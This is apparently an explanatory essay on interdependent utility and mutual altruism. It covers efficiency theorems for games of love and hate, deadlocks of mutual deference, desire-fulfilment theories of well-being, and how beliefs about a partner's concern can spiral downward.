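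Heifetz and colleagues reach the same conclusion under a weaker limit on how strongly people feel about each other. For two people with linear concern, Ray and Vohra's conditions require each weight to lie between −1 and 1, while Heifetz and colleagues require only that the product of the weights be below 1, so their theorem covers a pair with weights of 2 and 0.25. But they assume that utilities change smoothly, which Ray and Vohra do not need.

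Heifetz and colleagues call their condition "non-reinforcing mutual affection". Suppose people misjudge each other's happiness, and each then works out how happy they would be if those judgements were right. The condition requires that at least one person's recalculated happiness does not fully confirm the error made about them. With weights of 2 and 0.25, if both people overestimate each other's happiness by 1, A's recalculated happiness rises by 2, but B's rises by only 0.25. With weights of 1.2, the condition fails because both rise by 1.2, which is more than the original overestimate.

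In a larger group with linear concern, the condition applies to every subgroup, including the whole group. The table I − A from the equations for groups, reduced to the rows and columns of the people in the subgroup, must have a positive determinant. Three friends who give each other weights of 0.4 pass. With weights of 0.6, every pair still passes, but the determinant for all three is −0.512, so the group fails.

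The people in the model don't have to trace the loop. In what Heifetz and colleagues call an "affective equilibrium", each person correctly perceives how happy everyone else is and chooses their best action taking that happiness as given. A doesn't need to know whom B cares about, or how much. Ray and Vohra prove a related result for their games, that a change of action benefits a player exactly when it would benefit them if everyone else's happiness stayed fixed. So when people control only their own dishes, a couple can ignore the deeper layers of concern and still order well.

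Ray and Vohra use an example they credit to Bergstrom to show what can go wrong when feelings are too strong. Hatfield and McCoy hate each other, each with a weight of −2, and each can drink up to one unit of whiskey. The product of the weights is 4, so the fixed point reverses signs, and each man's utility falls when he drinks and rises when his enemy drinks. Both therefore abstain and get 0, although each would get one third if both drank. The outcome is also inefficient under direct concern, where both men drink and get −1, although each would get 0 if both abstained.

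Neither paper claims that efficient equilibria are the norm. Ray and Vohra say they are not arguing that games of love and hate are widespread, and Heifetz and colleagues cite earlier work showing that equilibria of most games are inefficient.

### When one person's choice directly affects the other

The theorems don't apply to a couple choosing a restaurant together, because one choice affects both meals. They don't apply to dividing food either, because one person can't eat what the other keeps. Heifetz and colleagues use this kind of limit to explain why Pearce found inefficient results in models where each generation eats part of a cake and leaves the rest to its descendants.

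A fixed amount of food can cause inefficiency even when ab is well below 1. In the spaghetti example of Heifetz and colleagues, A's weight is 2 and B's is 0.25, and each person starts with one unit of spaghetti and some money. They can trade at market prices but don't, so each keeps one unit. Their total utilities are 6 and 2.5. If A had about 0.3 units and B had the rest, the totals would rise to about 6.3 and 2.9. Both want A to have less, but selling spaghetti to B does not achieve this because B has to pay for it.

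A gift would solve this problem, because A wants to give and B wants to accept. Bergstrom reports that for two people, an equilibrium with both trade and voluntary gifts is efficient. This result fails when several people care about the same person. Suppose A and B each weight C's enjoyment at 0.6, and either can give up 1 unit to give C 1 unit. Neither gives alone, because the giver would lose 1 and gain only 0.6. If both gave, each would lose 1 and gain 1.2 from C's two gifts. C's welfare is a public good for A and B, so they need to coordinate their giving.

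Concern for each other can also mislead a couple about a shared purchase. Bergstrom concludes that a husband and wife should buy a car only if their private values, meaning what each would pay for their own use of it, add up to at least its price. Suppose the car costs $10,000, and each would pay $4,000 for their own use and another $2,000 for the other's enjoyment. Their private values total only $8,000, so they should not buy it, even though including the other $4,000 brings the total to $12,000. For any way of sharing the cost, they could skip the car and divide the money so that both had more private utility. Since they wish each other well, both would also have more total utility.

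Unselfish people may even do worse than selfish ones. For example, two students decide whether to study for an exam. A student who studies gets 2, whatever the other does. A student who doesn't study gets 0 if the other doesn't either, and −4 if the other does.

| | B studies | B does not study |
|---|---|---|
| A studies | 2, 2 | 2, −4 |
| A does not study | −4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Selfish students both study, because studying gives each a higher payoff whatever the other does. Now suppose each wants to maximise the average of the two payoffs. The average is 2 if both study, −1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. If A expects B not to study, A won't study either, because studying alone would lower the average from 0 to −1. The students now have a coordination problem that selfish students don't have, and they may both end up not studying even though both prefer that both study. Under direct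 concern, the equilibrium in which neither studies appears once each gives the other's payoff at least half the weight of their own.

The efficiency theorems don't cover this example because one student's choice directly changes the other's payoff. Ray and Vohra show that we can still write such games in their form, but then their conditions fail. Both students always have the same total, the average. When A studies, that total can be 2 or −1, depending on what B does. In Ray and Vohra's form, A's total can depend only on A's choice and B's total. So if A studies, A's total must be 2 when B's is 2, and −1 when B's is −1. The same applies to B. When both study, the equations therefore have at least two solutions, 2 for both and −1 for both, but the theorems require a single solution.

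### Kindness that weakens a threat

People often keep agreements because breaking them has consequences, but *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (Bernheim and Stark, 1988) argues that altruists may be extremely reluctant to punish a betrayal. Altruism can also make people easier to exploit, and the resulting behaviour can leave everyone in a family worse off.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen in a household. Each person has a chore that lowers their own well-being by 2 and raises the other's by 2.5. Each also cooks on some evenings and could leave the other without dinner, which would lower the other's well-being by 3 and leave the cook's unchanged.

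Two selfish people can each threaten to withhold dinner if the other skips a chore. They lose nothing by carrying out the threat, so both do their chores and gain 0.5. If each gives the other's private utility a weight of 0.5, withholding dinner lowers one's own total utility by 1.5, so neither believes the other's threat. Their concern for each other is too weak to replace the threat, because doing a chore takes away 2 and returns only 1.25 through the other person's benefit. Both skip their chores and gain nothing, although each would have a total utility of 0.75 if both did them. This example also breaks the efficiency theorems' rule about actions, since a chore directly benefits the other person.

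Bernheim and Stark also consider whether more love makes a couple happier, as Bergstrom recounts. Suppose A is unhappy by nature, with a private utility of −2, while B's is 1. A gives B's total utility a weight of 0.5. If B gives A's no weight, their totals are −1.5 for A and 1 for B. If B comes to love A with a weight of 0.5, B shares A's unhappiness and falls to 0, which in turn lowers A to −2. Both are less happy, even if neither could have chosen a better action. The efficiency theorems do not rule this out, because they compare actions while holding feelings fixed.

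## Why deferring to each other can leave nothing to decide on

The people who pressed spaghetti on each other both liked spaghetti. Now suppose that A and B have no tastes of their own to set aside. Each ranks the options only by what the other wants, which is deference, and the equations for total utility shrink to

U_A = U_B

U_B = U_A

With both weights at 1 and no private utilities, the nested equations state the same condition twice, so any equal totals satisfy them. Here are three solutions for the restaurant example, where each number is A's total and also B's.

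| Option | One solution | Another | A third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Italian | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Sandwiches | 1 | 9 | 1 |

Burgers come first in one column, sandwiches come first in the next, and all three options tie in the last. A and B must agree, but nothing determines what they agree on. We can call this an empty loop. It doesn't even rank dinner above going hungry, because a fourth row for skipping dinner could also hold any number.

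When the product of the weights is 1, the nested equations usually have no solution. Without private utilities they have too many.

The sentence "this sentence is true" has the same defect. If we call it true, what it states is the case, and if we call it false, what it states is not the case, so either label is consistent. No fact about the world favours one over the other. The better-known sentence "this sentence is false" fails in the opposite way, because calling it true implies that it is false, and calling it false implies that it is true. Two diners can create this problem too. Suppose there are only two restaurants, A wants whichever one B wants, and B wants whichever one A doesn't. No pair of definite wishes fits that description.

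### How little it takes to restore an answer

Suppose B likes sandwiches very slightly, with a private utility of 0.01 for sandwiches and 0 for everything else. A still defers completely, while B gives A's total utility a weight of 0.9. Then U_A = U_B and U_B = u_B + 0.9·U_A, so both totals equal u_B divided by 0.1, which is 0.1 for sandwiches and 0 for everything else. Both people therefore want sandwiches, entirely because of B's slight preference.

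B must also defer a little less than completely. If B's weight on A were 1, the total for sandwiches would have to equal itself plus 0.01, which is impossible. An AI system whose only goal is what its user wants would be in A's position. It would have no basis for a decision if the user also deferred to it.

If both people have tastes and both defer almost completely, the result depends on which of them defers slightly less. This is easy to see under the convention of Simon and colleagues, where s_A and s_B are the shares that A and B give to their own private utility. When both shares are tiny, the solution for each person is very close to

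(s_A·u_A + s_B·u_B) / (s_A + s_B)

With the original restaurant table and shares of 0.01 each, both people's totals are about 2 for burgers, 2.5 for Italian food and 1.5 for sandwiches, so they eat Italian. If B's share drops to 0.0001, the total for burgers rises to nearly 3 and they eat burgers instead. They choose burgers whenever A's share is more than about three times B's, and sandwiches whenever B's share is more than about five times A's. Two extremely deferential people can therefore end up following the preferences of whichever one is slightly less deferential. When both shares are zero, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

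### Averaging the wrong quantity

A modeller can create an empty loop by accident. It seems natural to describe a considerate person as someone whose utility is an average of their own utility and the other person's. Jamison warns against this when "own utility" means total utility. If A gives B's total a weight of one half, the equation is

U_A = ½·U_A + ½·U_B

Subtracting ½·U_A from both sides and simplifying gives U_A = U_B. A's private utility does not appear in this result, which would be the same if A gave B a weight of only one tenth. The equation therefore describes complete deference, although the modeller meant it to describe mild concern.

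Jamison argues that a person's total utility already is their preference, so it can't also be an ingredient in constructing that preference. Take an altruist whose partner cares only about their own payoff. Suppose the two have burgers, which are worth 3 to the altruist and 1 to the partner, so the partner's total is 1. If the altruist averages their private payoff with the partner's total, they get 2, which is between the two payoffs. If they average the two totals instead, they get 1, and would still get 1 if burgers were worth 300 to them. If both people average the totals, both equations reduce to U_A = U_B, which any pair of equal totals satisfies, whatever burgers are worth to either person.

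Private payoffs can still matter if they are the starting point for repeated adjustments, as in Jamison's own definition of total utility. If A and B start at 3 and 1 for burgers and each moves halfway towards the other, both reach 2 and stay there. Doing the same for the other two options gives 2.5 for Italian food and 1.5 for sandwiches, so they choose Italian.

If each instead adopts the other's ranking outright, and both do so at the same time, they never settle. If A starts out wanting burgers and B wants sandwiches, they swap preferences after one round and swap back after the next. Jamison's definition rules such people out because it requires a person's utility to increase with their own payoff. Taking turns would also stop the alternation. If A adopts B's ranking before B looks at A's, both want sandwiches, so they have sandwiches.

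### What is good for two people who want only each other's good?

An empty loop, like the one that left two people without dinner plans, becomes a problem in philosophy if getting what we want is what makes our lives go well. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) describes that view as one of the leading theories of well-being. In the simplest version, the fulfilment of people's desires is what is good in itself for them, and a desire is fulfilled if the thing desired happens, whether or not the person feels anything. Economists such as John Harsanyi adopted a version of this view. Earlier welfare economists had treated preferences as a way to measure well-being, but later ones came to think that well-being consists in satisfying them.

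Now suppose that A's only desire is that B's life go well, and B's only desire is that A's life go well. On the simple theory, a person is well off exactly when their desire is fulfilled, so A is well off exactly when B is. The theory is consistent with both being well off and with both being badly off. If B recovers from a painful illness, that changes nothing, because neither of them desires the recovery itself. A wants B to be well off, but on this theory the recovery makes B well off only if B desires it.

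The philosopher David Estlund wrote about benevolence of this kind in *Mutual Benevolence and the Theory of Happiness* (1990).

The loop leaves nothing to decide on only if each person wants the other's good as such and nothing else. If A wants B to be warm and fed, we can find out whether B is warm and fed without asking how A is doing, and then we know whether A's desire is fulfilled.

Other combinations of desires cause different problems. If A and B each want only that the other be badly off, then one of them is well off and the other isn't, but nothing determines which. If A wants only that B be well off, while B wants only that A be badly off, there is no consistent answer about who is well off. Heathwood describes a one-person version of that contradiction, in which someone full of self-loathing wants only to be badly off. If they are badly off, their one desire is fulfilled, so they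 are not badly off. If they are not badly off, that desire is frustrated, so they are badly off. Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, notes that some theories escape this paradox by grounding well-being in a person's judgements about what is good for them, but proposes another that affects those theories too.

Probably nobody is as single-minded as A and B, but a theory of well-being should still be able to explain why their lives are strange, and the simple desire theory doesn't determine whether those lives are good or bad. Mutual devotion is also supposed to be one of the best things in a life. Murayama (2021), in *What is special in being special to someone we love*, argues that mutual love has special value because each person becomes happy through the other's happiness and both recognise this. Such a couple has a loop, and if neither has any other source of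 happiness, each has to wait for the other to be happy first.

### Which desires count towards welfare

Philosophers who defend the desire theory already have reasons to leave some desires out. In Derek Parfit's standard example, he meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, strongly wants the stranger to be cured, and never learns that the cure took place. On the simple theory, the cure makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. Philosophers call this the scope problem, because people's desires extend far beyond their own lives. If a solution to this problem also excludes the desires of A and B, it removes the empty loop.

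Henry Sidgwick's solution, as Heathwood reports it, was to count only what a person desires for themselves, "not benevolently for others". This discards everything A and B want. It gives a definite answer, but the answer is that nothing can be good or bad for them, not even each other's company. Heathwood objects that devoted parents sometimes benefit when their children flourish, and that some of the desires involved are presumably altruistic.

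Mark Overvold proposed a more exact test. A desire counts towards your welfare only if what you desire can't be the case at a time when you don't exist. B can flourish when A doesn't exist, so A's desire for B's good doesn't count. But A's desire to be the one who makes B's life go well does count, because A has to exist for that to happen. If B has the matching desire about A, the loop returns. The test also has faults unrelated to loops. Heathwood points out that it excludes a fan's desire that their team win, however much the fan cares, and the philosopher David Velleman objected that it counts the desire to do one's duty even when doing it requires a great personal sacrifice.

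Heathwood has suggested counting only fulfilments that the person is aware of. This excludes the case of Parfit's stranger, since Parfit never hears of the cure. It can't solve the problem for A and B, because A has nothing to be aware of until something settles whether B is well off.

Barrett (2025) argues instead, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, that a desire can have a target as well as an object. The object is what the person wants to happen, and the target is the person for whose sake they want it. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own. The object is the same in both cases, and the strength of the desire can be too. Barrett therefore describes a desire as a relation between an agent, an object, a strength and a target. On this view, something is good for A to the extent that A wants it for A's own sake, as an end and not as a means.

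Barrett argues that desires can have different targets even when they are not a means to anything. You might want a friend's child to survive for the child's sake, for your friend's sake, or for nobody's sake in particular. This is a reply to the objection that the target only reflects some further goal. For example, the selfish father might want the award only as a means to the warm glow of having a successful child.

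A more important objection here is that Barrett's account may replace the old circularity with a new one. If wanting something "for B's sake" just means wanting it because it is good for B, then Barrett has used the idea of a person's good to explain a person's good. Barrett answers that you can want something for a person's sake without wanting it because it is good for them. A parent can tell a thriving but villainous child, "I want you to be virtuous, for your sake, even if it makes you worse off." Likewise, you can hope for a friend's sake that their campaign for a local ordinance succeeds, although the friend wants the ordinance only for the sake of disadvantaged neighbours. On Barrett's account, passing it then fulfils the friend's desire without adding to the friend's welfare. So two people could defer to each other's wishes without wanting each other's good, or the reverse.

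What happens to A and B depends on the targets of their desires. If each wants the other's life to go well purely for the other's sake, neither wants anything for their own sake. As with Sidgwick's restriction, nothing is then good or bad for either of them. This removes the loop, because A's good no longer depends on B's.

But Barrett also wants to explain why partners and parents gain when the people they love do well. He says that in a close relationship, one comes to want the other's life to go well for one's own sake too, and that this desire counts toward one's own welfare. Suppose the only thing A wants for A's own sake is B's good, and the only thing B wants for B's own sake is A's good. Then each one's welfare depends entirely on the other's. Barrett's distinction therefore removes the loop between two benevolent strangers but not between two lovers. The two-person problem needs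 something more, though this is no fault in his answer to the scope problem, which is about how far one person's desires reach.

### Giving welfare some content of its own

Neither A nor B has anything that is good for them regardless of how the other is doing. Theories of well-being differ on where they could find such a thing.

On an objective theory, some things are good for people whatever they want. If knowledge and health are among them, B's recovery is good for B, and so A's desire for B's good is at least partly fulfilled. But this means giving up the idea that a person's good must appeal to them. Heathwood finds it hard to believe that we can benefit someone by giving them things that will never interest them, and we are assuming that health interests B only as a part of being well off.

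Hedonism, which identifies well-being with pleasure and the absence of pain, also gives an answer. Even if A takes pleasure only in B's pleasure, and B only in A's, there is a fact about how each of them feels at any moment. Their moods may depend on each other's moods the day before, so the loop can affect how their happiness changes over time.

A desire theorist can keep the theory and admit that it doesn't determine what is good for A and B. This is a smaller concession than it might seem, because the slightest independent desire is enough to determine an answer. If B wants to hear a particular song for B's own sake, then hearing it is good for B and, through A's devotion, good for A. As with the taste for sandwiches, this works only if B's welfare doesn't depend so heavily on A's that the equations have no solution. Of these replies, this one changes the theory least and fits ordinary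 couples best, since they want many things besides each other's welfare, but it still provides no answer for a pair who want nothing else.

### No preference, a weak preference and a hidden one

A couple who can't choose a restaurant have usually already agreed on other things, such as that they will eat tonight. Two people in an empty loop about everything couldn't have agreed even on that. If real couples get into empty loops, these probably concern a short list of options between which neither person has a private preference. In that case, "I don't mind" is true. People can also say it to state a weak preference modestly or to hide a strong one politely, and experiments are needed to find out how listeners interpret it.

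A person with no preference may be indifferent or may only be deferring. An indifferent person has compared burgers with sandwiches and found them equally good, so if the burger place adds a free dessert, they choose burgers. A person who only defers has made no comparison of their own, so the dessert gives them no reason to choose burgers unless the other person wants them to have it. If both people only defer, no improvement to either one's meal can break the deadlock.

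When preferences are weak, the equations still have a solution, but it may not be worth finding. Dividing every number in the restaurant table by 100 keeps Italian food in first place for both people at weights of 0.5, because only the proportions matter. Italian food then beats burgers by about 0.0033 in A's total. If each minute of discussion lowers A's total by 0.01, even one minute loses A more than switching from burgers to Italian could gain. People in this position stall because they look for the best option when any good one would do.

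Hidden preferences do more damage, because people can't take each other's tastes into account without knowing them. In the original table, with weights of 0.5, suppose each person says "I don't mind" out of consideration and the other believes it. A then thinks B is equally happy with everything, so A's ranking is the same as A's private one, with burgers first. For the same reason, B wants sandwiches. If they had told each other their tastes, both would have wanted Italian food.

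These cases sound alike at the table, but we can tell them apart by privately asking A what they would order with a companion who likes everything equally, and how much they would pay to have it. Someone with no preference cannot name a dish, or picks one at random and would pay nothing for it. Someone with a weak preference names a dish but would give it up for a small amount of money. Someone with a hidden preference names a dish and a higher price than B would expect.

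## Caring about how much the other person cares

A and B may each know exactly what the other would order and still wonder how much the other cares about them. The answer matters if they have conditional concern, meaning that how much each cares depends on how much they believe the other cares in return.

In the earlier loops, each person's satisfaction depended on the other's, but the concern weights a and b were fixed. Here the weights can depend on each other too.

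### Responding to a person's character

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, wanted to explain why people in economic experiments give up money to help or harm strangers. He gives each person a fixed coefficient between −1 and 1, which is positive for altruists, zero for selfish people and negative for spiteful ones. If we write α_A and α_B for these coefficients, A's weight on B's payoff is

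a = (α_A + λα_B) / (1 + λ)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly people respond to each other's character. At 0 they ignore it, and at 1 they count the other's character as much as their own. Suppose α_A is 0.6, α_B is 0.2 and λ is 0.5. Then a is about 0.47 and b is about 0.33, so A is less generous to B than A's own character would suggest, and B is more generous to A than B's own character would suggest.

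Since these traits are fixed, the weights form no loop, but A responds only to whether B is kind in general. If B were generous to everyone except A, the formula would leave A's weight on B unchanged. This matters a great deal for a couple, though hardly at all for the anonymous strangers Levine was studying.

Levine needed λ to explain the ultimatum game, in which one player demands part of $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. He used 130 demands from the final rounds of experiments by Roth and colleagues in four countries. With the amounts rounded, 28% of the demands were for $5, 52% were for $6 and 20% were for $7. Players accepted every $5 demand, 82% of the $6 demands and 65% of the $7 demands.

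In Levine's account, the players in the middle group, who demand $6 themselves, are indifferent between accepting and rejecting a demand for $7. If λ is 0, this means that 3 + 7a = 0, so their weight on a stranger's money is −3/7. But players that spiteful would do better by demanding $7. A $7 demand is worth $3.71 to them and a $6 demand only $3.43, after accounting for rejections and their dislike of the other player's gain. Pure spite therefore can't explain both the rejections and the modest demands. With λ above 0, a large demand reveals that the proposer is spiteful, and even people with fairly little spite of their own will pay to punish a spiteful proposer.

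Levine settled on a λ of 0.45 and tested the model on another game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to grab most of a pot of money or pass and let it double. He used the final move to estimate how altruistic the altruists were, then predicted the earlier moves. The players' choices fell short of the best choices in his model by about 1.5 cents per game, compared with about 14.5 cents in a model of selfish players.

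Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, agrees that altruism responds to the other person's altruism, but objects that Levine's numbers imply that people are far nastier than they are. He says they imply that 72% of people would pay more than 25 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar, and that 20% would pay over 95 cents. When the stranger has average altruism, Levine's formula actually gives about 22 and 69 cents instead of 25 and 95, but these amounts are still hard to believe. Rotemberg also cites an experiment by Charness and Rabin in which 73% of participants gave up 100 units so that someone else would gain 400, which none of Levine's types would do for an average stranger.

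Other experiments support the basic idea without relying on Levine's numbers. Rotemberg cites Blount's finding that people respond differently to an offer when a computer has picked it at random. Sobel describes an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher in which people were more likely to reject an 80–20 split if the proposer could have offered an equal one. The money on offer was the same, so these people were reacting to what they inferred about the proposer.

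### Responding to intentions

In ordinary game theory, a player's utility depends on what the players do. In 1989, Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced "psychological games", in which utility can also depend on what the players believe. As Jamison notes, these games can represent pleasure and anger that depend on what people expected. For example, A might be hurt when B insists on sandwiches, but only if A had expected B to suggest Italian food.

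In 1993, Rabin used psychological games to model kindness. In Sobel's summary, each player maximises their own payoff plus a weight times the other's payoff, and the weight is positive if the other's behaviour seems nice and negative if it seems nasty. To judge whether B is being nice, A has to consider what B expects A to do. Booking a table at the burger place is kind if B expects A to come along, but it may be a way to avoid A if B expects A to be at the Italian restaurant.

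Rabin measures B's kindness by comparing what A expects to get from B with an equitable payoff, which is the average of the most and the least that B could give A without waste. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024), a computer science paper on checking such games automatically, works through a similar calculation. Player 1 can make a fair proposal, which gives player 2 a payoff of 5, or a greedy one, which gives player 2 either 9 or 1 depending on player 2's reply. If player 1 thinks the reply leading to 9 has probability p, the kindness of the fair proposal is

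5 − ½·(5 + 9p + 1·(1 − p)) = 2 − 4p

The fair proposal gives player 2 5 whether p is 0 or 0.75, but its kindness falls from 2 at p = 0 to −1 at p = 0.75. It falls because, at p = 0.75, player 1 believes that the greedy proposal would have left player 2 better off.

Beliefs about intentions can keep two people apart. In Sobel's example, a man prefers a boxing match and a woman prefers the opera, but both would rather go together. If they go together, the person who prefers that outing gets 2 and the other gets 1, while both get 0 if they go separately. Each weights the other's payoff at 0.8 if they expect to end up together, and at −0.8 if they expect to end up apart, because each then blames the other.

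Suppose both expect him to go to the match and her to go to the opera. If he joined her, he would gain 1 and she would gain 2, which is worth 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6 to him. He therefore goes to the match, and for the same reason she goes to the opera, so what they expected happens.

The deadlock requires that his opinion of her not change while he decides. Sobel contrasts this with a theory in which people care about their own identity. In that theory, joining her would make the man feel thoughtful and raise his weight to 0.8. Joining her would then be worth 2.6, so he would go.

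Segal and Sobel (1999), in *Tit for Tat*, derive a similar weight from a player's preferences over their own strategies, and give conditions under which it rises exactly when the other player behaves more nicely. They offer two measures of niceness, the best payoff that the other's behaviour makes available and the worst, which can disagree. Suppose B picks a restaurant for A. One serves A's favourite dish among many that A hates, and the other serves only decent dishes. The first is the nicer choice by the best payoff, because A can order the favourite, but the second is nicer by the worst payoff, because A can't end up with a dish they hate.

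Levine's approach avoids this problem. He points out that no notion of fairness obviously applies to every game, so his players respond to whether others are nice people and don't need to judge whether each action is fair. But they can't respond to how somebody feels about them in particular.

### Types that respond to types

Suppose we want A to respond to everything about B's character, including how B responds to people like A. A full description of B then has to include how B treats every type of person. Those types differ partly in how they treat other types, so the description never ends. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) runs into this circularity when it lets preferences depend on an opponent's type, and avoids it by choosing the set of possible preferences in advance.

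Describing types only by how they treat each other can also leave them indistinguishable. Imagine two types, X and Y, who are each generous to their own type and mean to the other. If we swap the labels, every statement about them remains true, so we can't use this description to work out which type somebody is. Suppose instead that cold people give everyone a weight of 0.1, while warm people give 0.6 to warm people and 0.1 to cold ones. We can recognise cold people without first sorting anyone else into types, and then recognise warm people by how they treat each other, so two labels and a short table of weights can replace the endless description.

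Gul and Pesendorfer (2016), in *Interdependent preference models as a theory of intentions*, give a general framework for such descriptions. Their "behavioral type" covers a person's observable characteristics and personality. They define a canonical space, or standard catalogue, of these types and give a condition for when a collection of types is equivalent to part of it. A modeller can then use a short list of types without writing out every layer of their responses to each other.

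They also use the framework to separate true generosity from strategic generosity. If B gives up sandwiches tonight only so that A will give up burgers next week, B's generosity is strategic. A can't tell from a single dinner which kind of generosity it is, so it is hard for people with conditional concern to know what they are responding to.

### When each underestimates the other

Suppose now that each person's weight responds to the other's present weight. Each sets their own weight at 0.1 plus 0.8 times the weight they believe the other has:

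a = 0.1 + 0.8 × (A's belief about b)

b = 0.1 + 0.8 × (B's belief about a)

If their beliefs are accurate, both weights are 0.5, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. Now suppose each starts to underestimate the other's weight by 0.1 and keeps making the same error as the weights change.

| Round | Each person's weight | What the other believes it is |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
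| 2 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Limit | 0.10 | 0 |

Both weights fall to 0.1. By then each person believes the other doesn't care at all, and this belief is still wrong by only 0.1.

The change is large enough to make the two people disagree about where to eat. With the original restaurant table and weights of 0.5, both want Italian food. If a small misjudgement on each side lowers the weights to 0.1, A wants burgers (worth 3.1, against 2.75 for Italian food) and B wants sandwiches (worth 3, against 2.75 for Italian food). If only A makes the error, A's weight falls to about 0.28 and B's to about 0.32, even though B judged A correctly throughout. A then wants burgers, while B still wants Italian food.

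The damage depends on how strongly people respond to each other. If r is the strength of this response, a lasting error on both sides lowers both weights by the error times r/(1 − r). With r at 0.8, the loss is four times the error. If each person's weight were instead 0.25 plus half of the weight they believe the other has, accurate beliefs would again give 0.5, but the same error would lower both weights only to 0.4.

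If each person matches the weight they believe the other has, r is 1 and any pair of equal weights is consistent. This is the empty loop again, with concern in place of preferences. A lasting underestimate now lowers both weights by the same amount every round, and nothing stops the decline.

The example depends on A's error persisting, but A could correct it by watching how B behaves. B's behaviour is often ambiguous, though, and if A puts every kindness down to good manners, A can go on for years underestimating how much B cares. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), a paper on altruism in the Prisoner's Dilemma, notes that models usually assume players know exactly how altruistic each other are, and argues that this assumption is rarely defensible outside the laboratory.

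One person can limit the damage by not reacting. If B holds b at 0.7 whatever A does, A's weight settles at 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58, even though A still underestimates B by 0.1. *Towards Decision Support in Reciprocation* (2016) studies a related effect in networks of people who repeatedly respond to each other's actions. Some people base their next action partly on their own last action, and others base it partly on a fixed level of kindness. When everyone acts at the same time and at most one person has a fixed level of kindness, everyone's actions approach a common limit. An eager person can move that limit by keeping to a suitable level of kindness.

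### A warm state and a cold state

People may not adjust their concern so gradually. In Rotemberg's model, most people are mildly altruistic and expect at least minimal altruism from others. Someone who shows less makes them angry, and they then take pleasure in harming that person. Showing more than the minimum has a much smaller effect.

A simplified version has a threshold but no anger. Suppose each person gives a weight of 0.6 if they believe the other's weight is at least 0.3, and 0.1 otherwise. The stable states are then both weights at 0.6 or both at 0.1. Rotemberg reports a similar possibility in a model by Charness and Rabin, where people may punish each other because they expect more generosity than anyone shows.

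Small errors do no harm in the warm state. If A underestimates b by 0.1, A believes b is 0.5, which is still well above the threshold. An underestimate of more than 0.3 lowers A's weight to 0.1. If B notices, B's weight drops too, and the pair enters the cold state.

Correcting the original mistake no longer helps, because each person now correctly believes that the other's weight is 0.1. In the gradual version, accurate beliefs would return both weights to 0.5. Here, two people who honestly tell each other how much they currently care will stay at 0.1. To change this, each would need to tell the other, "I would care more if you did."

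Actions can also change how much two people care about each other. In the restaurant table, a person whose weight is 0.6 asks for Italian food, while a person whose weight is 0.1 asks for their own favourite. Requests therefore reveal weights, provided that people ask for what they want. If B asks for sandwiches as an opening bid, A may conclude that b is 0.1 and insist on burgers, which B then takes as proof that A doesn't care. Two people can move from the warm state to the cold one this way. To avoid this, each may wait for the other to show some concern before saying anything, so neither speaks first.

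To leave the cold state, somebody has to suggest Italian food before they want it. Suppose A does, and B takes the suggestion at face value. B's weight rises to 0.6 and B agrees. Once A notices the change in B, A's weight rises too, and A's generosity, which began as a strategy, becomes genuine. The attempt fails if B suspects a tactic. To convince B, A may have to be generous several times, or be generous when A has little to gain from it.

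The outcome also depends on when each person responds. If A is at 0.6 and B is at 0.1, and both respond at the same time, A drops to 0.1 and B rises to 0.6, and they keep swapping every round. If B responds first, both end up warm, and if A responds first, both end up cold. It therefore helps if a person who has just made a generous gesture keeps it up for a while.

### What reports from couples can show

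Psychologists study the same question in close relationships as perceived partner responsiveness, roughly how much people feel that a partner understands, values and supports them. Sandra Murray and John Holmes have examined how people who doubt a partner's regard protect themselves, for example by keeping their distance. Other research examines people's tendency to underestimate how much others like them. In the examples above, a person who underestimates how much the other cares withdraws, which gives the other a reason to withdraw too.

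A survey might find that people who feel less valued by their partners also treat them less generously. Doubt about being valued may have made these people withdraw, but the correlation would not establish this. They may have judged correctly that their partner was cool toward them, or a low mood may have made them feel unloved and also behave badly. People may also guess a partner's feelings from their own, in which case their own lack of concern would cause the doubt.

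Following couples over time helps show whether doubt or withdrawal comes first, but something else, such as stress at work, could still cause both. In a stronger test, researchers would change what a randomly chosen group believes about their partners' regard, then measure how they treat their partners. This could show that the belief affects behavior, though changing it for an afternoon may not have the same effect as years of doubt.

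Testing for underestimation also requires asking the partner how much they care. If A guesses that B's concern is 5 out of 10 and B reports 7, A may have underestimated B, or B may have exaggerated. Underestimation starts a downward spiral only if each person's concern depends on how much they believe the other cares. If the 0.8 in the example were 0, both people could misjudge each other indefinitely without caring any less.

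### Does love require being seen?

Besides keeping a relationship going, knowing that the other person cares may be part of what love is. In a draft philosophy paper, *Really looking and being seen*, Diehl (2024) argues that we fully see another person, in the way love involves, only if we put them in a position to feel seen.

Diehl responds to Iris Murdoch, who thought of love as a kind of attention. On her view, to love somebody is to grasp that they are real and valuable apart from our own wishes. Diehl accepts much of this but thinks that Murdoch makes the lover too much like a spectator. David Velleman describes love in similar terms, as marvelling at another person. Kieran Setiya holds that the kind of acquaintance that makes love rational need not be mutual, and that we can have it even with human beings who cannot register our presence.

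Diehl's main example comes from the philosopher Michael Stocker. You are ill and bored in hospital, and Smith keeps crossing town to visit you. You thank him, but then learn that he comes only because he thinks it is his duty. A child saved from drowning is still alive even if the rescuer acted selfishly, but a visit made for the wrong reason takes away your reason to feel cheered up. Diehl concludes that the visit is a way of communicating care, and that it succeeds only if it shows you that Smith cares about what you are going through.

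The visit does more than pass on information, so it would be worth making even if you already knew that your friend cares and your friend knew that you knew. Diehl compares it with Charles Taylor's example of a passenger on a sweltering train who remarks to a neighbour that it is hot. The neighbour already knew that, but the remark makes the heat something the two of them share.

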